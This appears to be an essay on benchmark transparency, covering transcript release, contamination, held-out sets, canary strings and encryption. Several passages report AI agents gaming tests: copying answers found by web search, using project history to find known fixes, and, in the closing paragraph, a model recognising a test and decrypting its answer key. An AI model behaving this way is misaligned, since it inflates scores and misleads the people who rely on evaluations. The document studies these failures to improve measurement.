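Evaluators can publish transcripts in encrypted form so that web crawlers collect only scrambled text. HAL does this, and its software includes a decryption command, so researchers need only a few extra minutes to read the files. Encryption works well against accidental contamination, but it does not stop a developer who wants the data, because a key that every researcher can get is also available to developers. It also does not make personal data or attack instructions safe to release. It suits benchmarks whose items are already public, where the transcripts mainly add worked solutions.

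Evaluators can redact the sensitive parts of a transcript before releasing it. This works for access keys and email addresses, which have recognisable forms. Private tasks are harder to redact because their details appear in every command the agent gives and every reply it receives. An evaluator who removes all of these details may also remove evidence of cheating. Checking thousands of long logs by hand takes too much work, and automatic tools will miss some sensitive details. The evaluator also chooses what to delete, so readers have to trust the party whose work they are checking. Marking each deletion with its length and reason would at least show readers how much is missing.

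The third option is to give full transcripts to people who ask and who agree not to pass them on. It protects private tasks and hazardous material better than the other two, and a handful of independent readers may be enough to find a serious fault. But the owner decides who gets access and may refuse the critics most likely to find a fault. An approved reader who finds one may be unable to quote the evidence, so everyone else has to trust the reader. Requests also take time. The informal checks of METR's data in December 2025 happened within days because nobody had to apply for access.

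An evaluator with private tasks can combine three approaches, since the marks are much less sensitive than the transcripts. It could publish the marks, the reviewers' verdicts and the analysis code, release full transcripts for tasks that are already public, and let outside readers inspect a sample of the rest. The sample has to be random, and someone other than the evaluator should draw it. If the readers found no cheating in a sample of 100 successful runs, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of all the successes were invalid, provided that the readers can recognise cheating.

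## The arguments for and against publishing test items

The decision to release transcripts depends on whether the test items are published at all. Benchmark owners differ widely on this. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, whereas Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that only twelve of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, are public. Owners also withhold some items because their content is hazardous, regardless of how publication would affect scores.

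### The argument for publishing

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what is in the items, because they may reward something other than what the benchmark's title suggests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang et al., 2026) gives an example from Task 15 of bAbI, an old test of basic deduction. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. Jiang and colleagues grouped together items on which the same models tended to succeed. If the test measured only deduction, the animal in the answer shouldn't have mattered, but the groups matched it almost perfectly. One group contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf", and the last contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. A model's score therefore depends partly on which animals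 it tends to name. This pattern isn't visible in the total score, and explaining the groups required the items and their answers.

Items are also often faulty. An answer key may be wrong, a question may be ambiguous, or a test may reject correct work. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and developers may spend months trying to gain the other ten points.

Publishing test items lets outsiders find faults that the authors miss. Authors know what they meant by a question, so they easily overlook other ways to read it. They can also pay for only a few reviewers, while a popular public benchmark has many users with a reason to look closely at the items their own models failed.

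If the items are secret, readers have to trust whoever holds them that the questions are sound, that the scoring rule was applied as described, and that no developer saw the items in advance. Readers of FrontierMath results need a good deal of this trust, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the hardest tier, with solutions. Epoch AI discloses the arrangement, but a reader who compares an OpenAI model with a competitor's still has to trust that OpenAI didn't train on the problems.

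Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should release the content of each item along with the test conditions, the model's response and the score, all in a standard format, wherever law and ethics allow. Their archive, OpenEval, holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items.

Much of their case rests on methods that designers of school and psychological tests have used for decades. One of these is to calculate an item's discrimination, which is the correlation, across models, between the mark $x_i$ on that item and the total on all the others:

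$$r_i = \operatorname{corr}\Big(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big)$$

A good item has a clearly positive $r_i$, because models that do well on the rest of the test also tend to get it right. If $r_i$ is near zero or negative, strong models fail the item at least as often as weak ones, and a likely reason is a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Jiang and colleagues analysed 567 MMLU items using results from 66 models. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed version, had a smaller share of weak items but still contained some.

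This is a stronger argument for publishing marks than for publishing questions, because anyone can calculate $r_i$ from a table of marks with anonymous item numbers. Someone still has to read the suspicious items to find out what is wrong with them, but that could be an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### The argument for withholding

Developers gather much of their training text from the web in bulk, and it can include published test items, either from the benchmark's own files or from copies in papers, forum posts and study sites. A model trained on a question followed by its answer becomes more likely to give that answer. Developers can filter out known test items, and benchmark owners can help by adding canary strings, which are unique markers that identify a file as test data. But a filter that looks for exact overlaps will miss translations and paraphrases.

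Even if an agent never saw an item in training, it may be able to find the answer during the test by searching the web or looking through files in the execution environment.

Either kind of exposure inflates scores. Suppose a model can solve a proportion $p$ of the items unaided, and it knows or finds the answers to a proportion $c$, which are as hard as the rest on average. Its score is then

$$s = p + c\,(1 - p)$$

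A model that would otherwise score 60% scores 68% if it has memorized the answers to a random 20% of the test items. A model that would otherwise score 95% gains only one point from the same contamination. Equal contamination therefore helps weak models more than strong ones and makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

The last premise is that nobody can reliably remove the effect afterwards. An evaluator can't work out both $p$ and $c$ from $s$ alone, and retraining a large model without the items would cost far more than any benchmark is worth. Publication is also irreversible, while an owner who keeps an item secret can still publish it later.

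### How often items are faulty

Three audits in 2026 tested the premise about faults. They differ in who checked the items and how the auditors chose them.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to items | All 500 public | 731 tasks in the public set | All but 12 private |
| Auditor | OpenAI, which had selected the 500 | OpenAI, an outsider | Epoch AI, the owner |
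| Items reviewed closely | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged | Review of all four tiers with AI assistance, followed by human review |
| Result | At least 59.4% of the 138 flawed | About 30% of the 731 broken | Errors in 42% of the original 350 |

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty items from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix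 fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't part of the task. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the true figure may be higher. The other 362 problems probably have few tests that are too strict, since o3 kept passing them. They could have many that are too lax, but an audit of failures can't detect those.

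In the same report, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then inspected each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task in a separate check, which found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

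The estimate of about 30% could be too low, because the other 445 tasks didn't get a close review. It could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. "Not broken" wasn't their most common label for any of the 286. The filter may have been very accurate, or people may tend to find problems when they know that every task is suspect. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in a few dozen tasks that the filter had passed.

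OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks because it reports its own models' scores on them. But the tasks are public, so anyone can open the Pylint problem and check OpenAI's complaint.

FrontierMath offers no such check. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total six times what its first estimate implied. Some of these errors were presumably not fatal, since the share of problems corrected or removed is higher than the share flagged for fatal errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. Part of the increase probably comes from corrected problems on which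 the old scorer rejected right answers.

The percentages show that faults are common even after expert review, but not that private benchmarks are worse, because the auditors used different standards on different kinds of task. There is less evidence that outsiders are needed to find faults, since Epoch AI found the largest share in its own benchmark. Better tools may have mattered more than wider access. OpenAI says current models can inspect tests and attempts in far more depth than was practical before. But while the 7% estimate stood, outsiders could test it on only a handful of public problems, and they can't check most of the corrections either.

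### Detecting exposure in training

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to write new items that match the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They commissioned 1,205 new problems (GSM1k) from human writers who used no language models, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, testers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

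The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them in almost every version and size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This fits the formula above, since a model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from knowing the answers. Even the affected models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, still solved over half of the new problems, although its accuracy fell by 6%. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because school arithmetic no longer separates leading models.

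This method depends on the new items being as hard as the old ones. If they are harder, every model looks contaminated. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8k, and found that each model scored about the same on both sets. The method also misses small effects. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error on 1,205 problems is 1.3 points, and the old score adds further uncertainty. A matching set can also be expensive. One for FrontierMath would take hundreds of new problems from research mathematicians.

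A drop on new items doesn't show what caused it, either. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k, assuming that models assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops without assigning the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that judged steps of reasoning, which may have passed on information about the solutions even if the problems weren't in Math-Shepherd's training data. Conversely, the Llemma models scored about as well on the new problems as on the old, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

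Evaluators can also try to get a model to recite a test item. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each task's description, reference fix and tests, and 15 turns to elicit details. One judge model graded how much new information the responses contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced some tasks in detail. Gemini gave the substance of a task and its fix from the task's identifier alone, and Claude quoted a code comment word for word.

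Recall is strong evidence that a model has seen the material, but OpenAI published only examples, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. A model can also benefit from a text that it can't quote, so failure to recall proves little. Recall also doesn't show how much seeing the material raised the score. OpenAI's evidence on that is indirect, and comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

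Later scores support the same conclusion. The eight leading models on Vals AI's ranking in September 2026 all scored at least 93.4%, so each failed at most 33 of the 500 problems. Even if every failure was on one of the 82 or so flawed problems, each model passed at least 49 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Some of those passes may be good guesses, and some of the flaws may be less serious than the reviewers thought. But for many of the passes, the most likely explanation is that the model had learned the original fix.

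Keeping the test items secret would have prevented only part of this exposure, because Django's code and release notes are public and models learn from them whether or not anyone turns them into a test.

An easier method is to compare results by date. If a model solves 70% of the bugs that programmers fixed before its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data end) and 50% of similar bugs fixed afterward, it may well have seen the earlier fixes in training. But the later bugs may be harder, the stated cutoff may be wrong, or the developer may have added newer material in later training. The method also fails if an agent can look up the newer fixes online.

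If a benchmark's owner knows which items a developer has, it can compare a model's scores on those items with its scores on the rest. In FrontierMath's easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of those held out from it. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. These results give no sign of a leak, but they can't rule out a modest one, because the ten-point difference in the easier tiers comes from about 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

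### Agents that find the answer during the test

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested web-searching agents on six sets of medical questions. Wang and colleagues looked for search results that pointed to benchmark pages, pages that contained the question or its source passage, and pages that also gave the answer. Earlier researchers had only matched web addresses on Hugging Face. That method misses exam forums and study sites, and it can count a visit to a dataset page as a leak even if the page shows no answers. Wang and colleagues added a measure of text overlap with the question and had a language model judge whether each page revealed the answer. On one benchmark, the judge found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had identified and raised no false alarms.

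Their main test agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. On a question from another benchmark, the agent found the answer on the study site Chegg, dropped its reasoning and gave that answer. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from a similar test, MedQA.

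The effect of this on the scores is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test. The figure appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which the search returned no benchmark pages. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two percentage points, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance with so few questions. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better when the search returned no benchmark pages. Questions that lead to benchmark pages may differ in difficulty from those that don't.

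A better experiment keeps the tasks the same and removes access to the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* did this with SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. It was published by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. Jain blocked network access, except to a list of sites that distribute software packages, and also removed each project's history from the environment until the agent had finished. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 percentage points. Press reports in mid-2026 that the model lost about 14% without internet access left out the removal of project history. Because Jain made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the internet alone.

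The transcripts suggest that web access mattered more than the project history. Jain used a model to audit all 731 attempts, and it judged that Opus had found the published fix online in 57% of them and in the project history in 9%. In total, 63% of Opus's successes relied on a fix it had looked up. The score fell by much less than that because Opus could solve most of those tasks unaided. If we assume that Opus can solve 73% of tasks unaided and that it looked up the fix for 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved), the formula above predicts a score of 88%, very close to the actual 87.1%.

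The share of passes that involve cheating can greatly overstate how much cheating inflates a score. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) covers a separate review by Datacurve, which found the complete project history in SWE-bench Pro's containers. About 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's relied on that history. But Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point in Jain's sealed environment. The model may have been able to solve those tasks without the history, or the two studies may have used different prompts. Prompts could matter because Jain reports that instructions to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to look up the fix.

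The effect also differs between models, so no standard correction would work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and 4.0 at medium effort, while GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 points at its highest listed setting. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor has some interest in the conclusion, since Jain recommends tests built from non-public code and Cursor has such a test, but publishing its own model's poor result makes the study more credible.

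Jain's figures may overstate the leak, because an agent without web access also loses legitimate help such as software documentation. But Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, stopped using SWE-bench Pro because of the leak before OpenAI's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from project histories.

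Such restrictions are less necessary when the problems are unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web during the test because they can find mathematical papers there but not the problems. The evaluator can then measure the model with the tools it would have in normal use.

### Replies from both sides

Supporters of withholding can reply that an owner can have items checked for faults without publishing them. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath is the best evidence for this, but it also shows the weakness of relying on owners, who decide when to look and what to report. An owner who cared less about accuracy could have left the 7% estimate in place. An outside auditor with access to the items would be a better safeguard, though readers would have to trust the auditor.

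Supporters of publishing can reply that secret items leak when they are used. To test a model through an API, an evaluator has to send every question to the developer or another provider. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought developers would probably not train on the problems, but held back a few finished ones in case the rest leaked. The evaluator keeps the answers, which limits the damage, but a developer that saved the questions could pay experts to solve them. Contracts against retaining data reduce the risk for evaluators who can negotiate them.

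Withholding items also doesn't stop developers from training for a test's style. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the drops on GSM1k came from developers who collected training data resembling the benchmark, or who chose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Neither practice requires any test item to be in the training data. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A model that practises on thousands of arithmetic problems may become better at arithmetic, but its score may be a poor guide to its ability in other kinds of mathematics. An evaluator can't detect this with secret items in the same style, and needs items of a different kind.

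Jiang and colleagues argue that publishing test items helps against contamination, because developers can filter out only the items they know about, and outsiders can investigate a claim of clean training data only if they know what to look for. This is a good argument for developers who want to avoid contamination, but publication offers no protection against those who don't, or against agents that search the web. Jiang and colleagues also accept held-out sets, access for verified researchers and delayed publication, so their position is closer to the case for withholding than their paper's title suggests.

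Some items are safe to publish because nobody knows the answer yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test consists of open mathematical problems from a public website. People or AI systems have solved 17 of the problems since the test began. Epoch AI lists these solutions and notes that they all came after the knowledge cutoff of every model it has evaluated. But once a solution is public, that problem has the same weakness as any other published item.

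### Which premises hold for which tests

The case for publishing is stronger for tests built from public material, such as repaired bugs and old exam questions. The answers are already online, so keeping the list of items secret protects little. Coding tests of this kind are also likely to have faults, because programmers wrote the original tests to check one particular fix, not to judge every possible solution. The evaluator still has to keep agents away from the known answers. Withholding items can work if the material isn't public, as with private code.

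The case for withholding is stronger for original questions with short answers, like those in FrontierMath, because a model can get them right just by memorising the final number. The owner should still publish a few examples and the scores for each item, and should let an outsider audit the unpublished questions, because they are no less prone to errors than others.

Keeping test items secret becomes less valuable as models get better at solving them. When the best models can solve 95% of the items without having seen them before, publishing the items can raise their scores by at most five percentage points, and evaluators can no longer learn much from the test. Zhang and colleagues took this view of GSM1k, promising to release it once three open models of different origins had reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.

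The premise that nobody can undo exposure is true for training but only partly true for web access. An evaluator who finds that an agent looked up answers online can rerun the test in a sealed environment, as Jain did, if the model is still available. If the model learned the answers in training, the evaluator needs new items.

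## Ways of releasing some test items and withholding others

Most benchmark owners choose something between publishing every item and publishing none. They can divide the items into sets with different access rules, publish them in a form that developers' crawlers should skip or can't read, or keep replacing them. Each method blocks some of the ways the answers could reach a model, but not all of them.

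### ARC Prize's public, semi-private and private sets

In ARC Prize's first two benchmarks, each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists four sets of tasks for ARC-AGI-1: 400 easy public tasks for learning the format, 400 harder public tasks for researchers to test their own systems, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks.

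The private set is for the foundation's competition. Entrants submit a complete program, which runs without sending the tasks to any outside company. This set can't be used to test commercial models, because their developers don't share the weights. To test those models, an evaluator has to send every task to the developer's servers, which could in principle store it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the foundation added the semi-private set for such models when it opened the leaderboard. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but outside companies have received them. METR also sends its private tasks to outside companies when it tests models through an API.

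ARC Prize protects its unpublished tasks mainly by contract. Its testing policy requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't keep the tasks or the replies. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, because a model's search queries could reveal a task. Some of its donors are AI companies, but no donor gets privileged access to the unpublished tasks. ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

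A developer's data retention rules can prevent a test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic later offered customers a system that it said had privacy similar to zero data retention.

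The rule can also change the conditions of the test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's models that scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The zero-retention version of OpenAI's interface didn't allow the model to call tools, and the interface was unstable during the official run. Land gives both as likely reasons for the gap, along with a real loss of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

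Readers can inspect the testing code and, for the public tasks, the models' outputs, the costs and the score on each task. An academic panel reviews the policy but not each result. Readers therefore have to trust ARC Prize for the semi-private score, unless it can supply a cryptographic proof.

### When private items resemble public ones

A private test set can lose much of its value even if nobody leaks it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their private tasks closely resemble the public ones, so a developer can prepare for them by training on a very large number of similar tasks.

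ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could use a benchmark's public tasks to prepare a model for the private ones. The model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and tries to solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this loop could produce millions of tasks, enough that most of the private tasks would resemble ones the model had practised.

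The evidence that models have seen a lot of ARC material comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt represents each grid as numbers and mentions neither the benchmark nor any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses to display those numbers. Public tasks use the same colours, so this doesn't suggest the model had seen private ones. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether this exposure was deliberate or measure how much it raised scores.

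ARC Prize deliberately gave the private games in ARC-AGI-3 mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one.

Scores on the 25 public games are now weak evidence of general ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model, after seeing only three of the games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for coding agents on the public games, but treats them as evidence only about those games, partly because the models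 came out after the games.

But readers can no longer learn much by comparing a model's public and private scores, since the sets differ by design. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. The GPT-5.6 Sol results quoted earlier (13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on ARC Prize's own test) fit the paper's description better, though the settings may have differed.

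### FrontierMath's held-out problems and the dispute over access

FrontierMath has twelve public problems that show the format, and the rest are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* includes the full prompt and links to the code, so readers can see how the test works. Epoch AI provides complete transcripts only for the public problems, behind a check that keeps bots out. OpenAI has the solutions to some of the private problems, and Epoch AI withholds the remaining solutions from it.

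Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as the sponsor but didn't explain what OpenAI owned or could see. Critics objected, including in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. By 21 January 2025, Fortune had reported the story in Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

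Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50. That set was still unfinished, and OpenAI would get only the statements for it. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open.

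OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more to readers of o3's score than its funding of the benchmark. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Such a promise is hard to verify, and it doesn't stop a developer from testing successive versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that scores best. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. He said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set, which wasn't ready when OpenAI announced the score. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

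Epoch AI later added Tier 4, the hardest tier, where it withholds the statements of the held-out problems from OpenAI as well as the solutions. This is safer because OpenAI can't pay someone to solve a problem it hasn't seen.

Even a secret problem may turn out easier than its author intended. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about, which let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI allows models to use published papers, so this wasn't contamination, but the problem tested something different from what its author had in mind.

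### Comparing public and held-out scores

If exposure has inflated a model's score on public items, the model should do worse on held-out items of the same difficulty. Suppose it scores $p_1$ on $n_1$ public items and $p_2$ on $n_2$ held-out ones. The items are different, so the paired test described earlier isn't available, and the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

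If a model scores 80% on 100 released items and 70% on 100 withheld items, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0021} \approx 0.061$, or 6.1 points. The ten-point gap is then about 1.6 standard errors. If exposure had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. With 400 items in each set, the standard error halves to 3.0 points and the same gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times.

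This calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The simplest way to make them so is to write all the items first and then choose at random which to publish. Any remaining difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error covers. A benchmark's owner can also use test results to match the sets' difficulty. ARC Prize reports that the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 differ in difficulty by less than one percentage point, measured by both human and AI performance.

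If the sets aren't matched, testing a model whose training data can't include the public items helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of exposure. If an older model scores 60% on the public items and 55% on the held-out ones, the public set is probably about five points easier, which would explain about half of the newer model's ten-point gap. This correction is rough because a difference in difficulty may affect weak and strong models differently.

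ARC Prize uses this comparison to decide whether to accept submitted systems. For ARC-AGI-2, it considers the public and semi-private scores to be in good agreement if they differ by no more than three points. It allows ten points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, whose sets are less evenly matched. Three points is very strict for a semi-private set of 120 tasks. At a score of 73%, the standard error on that set alone is about four points, so a system that had never seen any of the tasks would exceed the limit nearly half the time. Land's gap of 3.2 points is just over the current limit but could easily be due to chance.

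Agreement between the sets is also limited as evidence because a system that had seen both would score about the same on each. ARC Prize therefore also tracks changes in the gap between the scores, reasoning that it would narrow if the semi-private tasks became more exposed. But the gap would also narrow if developers stopped training on the public tasks, or if models came close to solving everything. The fully private set could help distinguish these cases, but ARC Prize can't test commercial models on it without exposing it too.

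FrontierMath's held-out sets can detect only large effects, since the margin in the easier tiers is about 15 points. To gain 15 points, a model that could solve 42% of the problems without leaked answers would have to know the answers to about a quarter of the problems that OpenAI can see. A developer could gain several points from a smaller leak without any clear sign in this comparison.

Very small sets also make the formula unreliable. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 that it didn't. By the formula, the 30-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the 18 solved problems between the two groups, gives a probability of about 7% for a result at least this unlikely. That agrees with Epoch AI's judgement that the difference isn't significant.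 A leak would also be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out ones. So did GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model. Epoch AI found that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 held out.

### Canary strings

An owner who publishes test items can still mark them. Each task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a canary string, which is a long identifier that would never occur in ordinary text by chance. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that if a finished model can reproduce the string, the developer probably didn't delete every file that contained it.

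Canaries take almost no effort to add, and they let anyone inspect every item. They prevent accidental training only if the developer checks its training data for them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that they don't work against a developer who wants the test data to raise its scores. They also fail when someone copies a question into a forum post or a paper without the canary, and they don't stop agents from searching the web for the items during a test.

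The BIG-bench string has ended up in training data anyway. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training for conversation, could both reproduce it. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for at least four of the 19 tasks tested, including the original ARC.

The recalled code is better evidence of exposure than the canary string. People quote the string when they write about canaries, so a model could learn it from a discussion without seeing a test item. A model that can't produce the string may still have seen the items, because a developer can delete the string and keep the rest of the file. Readers can therefore treat a recalled canary as a reason to suspect exposure, but they need other evidence to estimate the effect on a score.

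### Encryption and licences

Encryption protects test items, as it does HAL's transcripts, from crawlers whose operators don't check for canaries. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) recommends that benchmark owners publish test data in encrypted form with the key beside it. A password-protected zip file is enough. The paper also recommends a "No Derivatives" licence, a standard copyright licence that doesn't allow people to share altered versions of a work, to stop them from posting decrypted copies. Some owners, such as METR, also ask developers not to train on the items.

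The items can still leak through other publications. Jacovi and colleagues advise dataset hosts such as Hugging Face not to display test items in their online viewers, and researchers not to print them in papers. Their paper also counts prompts that contain solved examples as test data. A single plain-text copy can undo the protection, since crawlers will find it and nobody can reverse the training runs that used it.

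Anyone can decrypt the file, so readers can still check everything, but encryption protects only against accidental collection. A licence gives the owner grounds to complain if a developer trains on the items, but the owner must first find out what the developer trained on, and developers rarely publish their training data.

When Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting test data, the main danger was a crawler that copies text without understanding it. Agents can run programs and follow instructions, so they can open an encrypted file as a researcher would. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and had decrypted the answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records the case.

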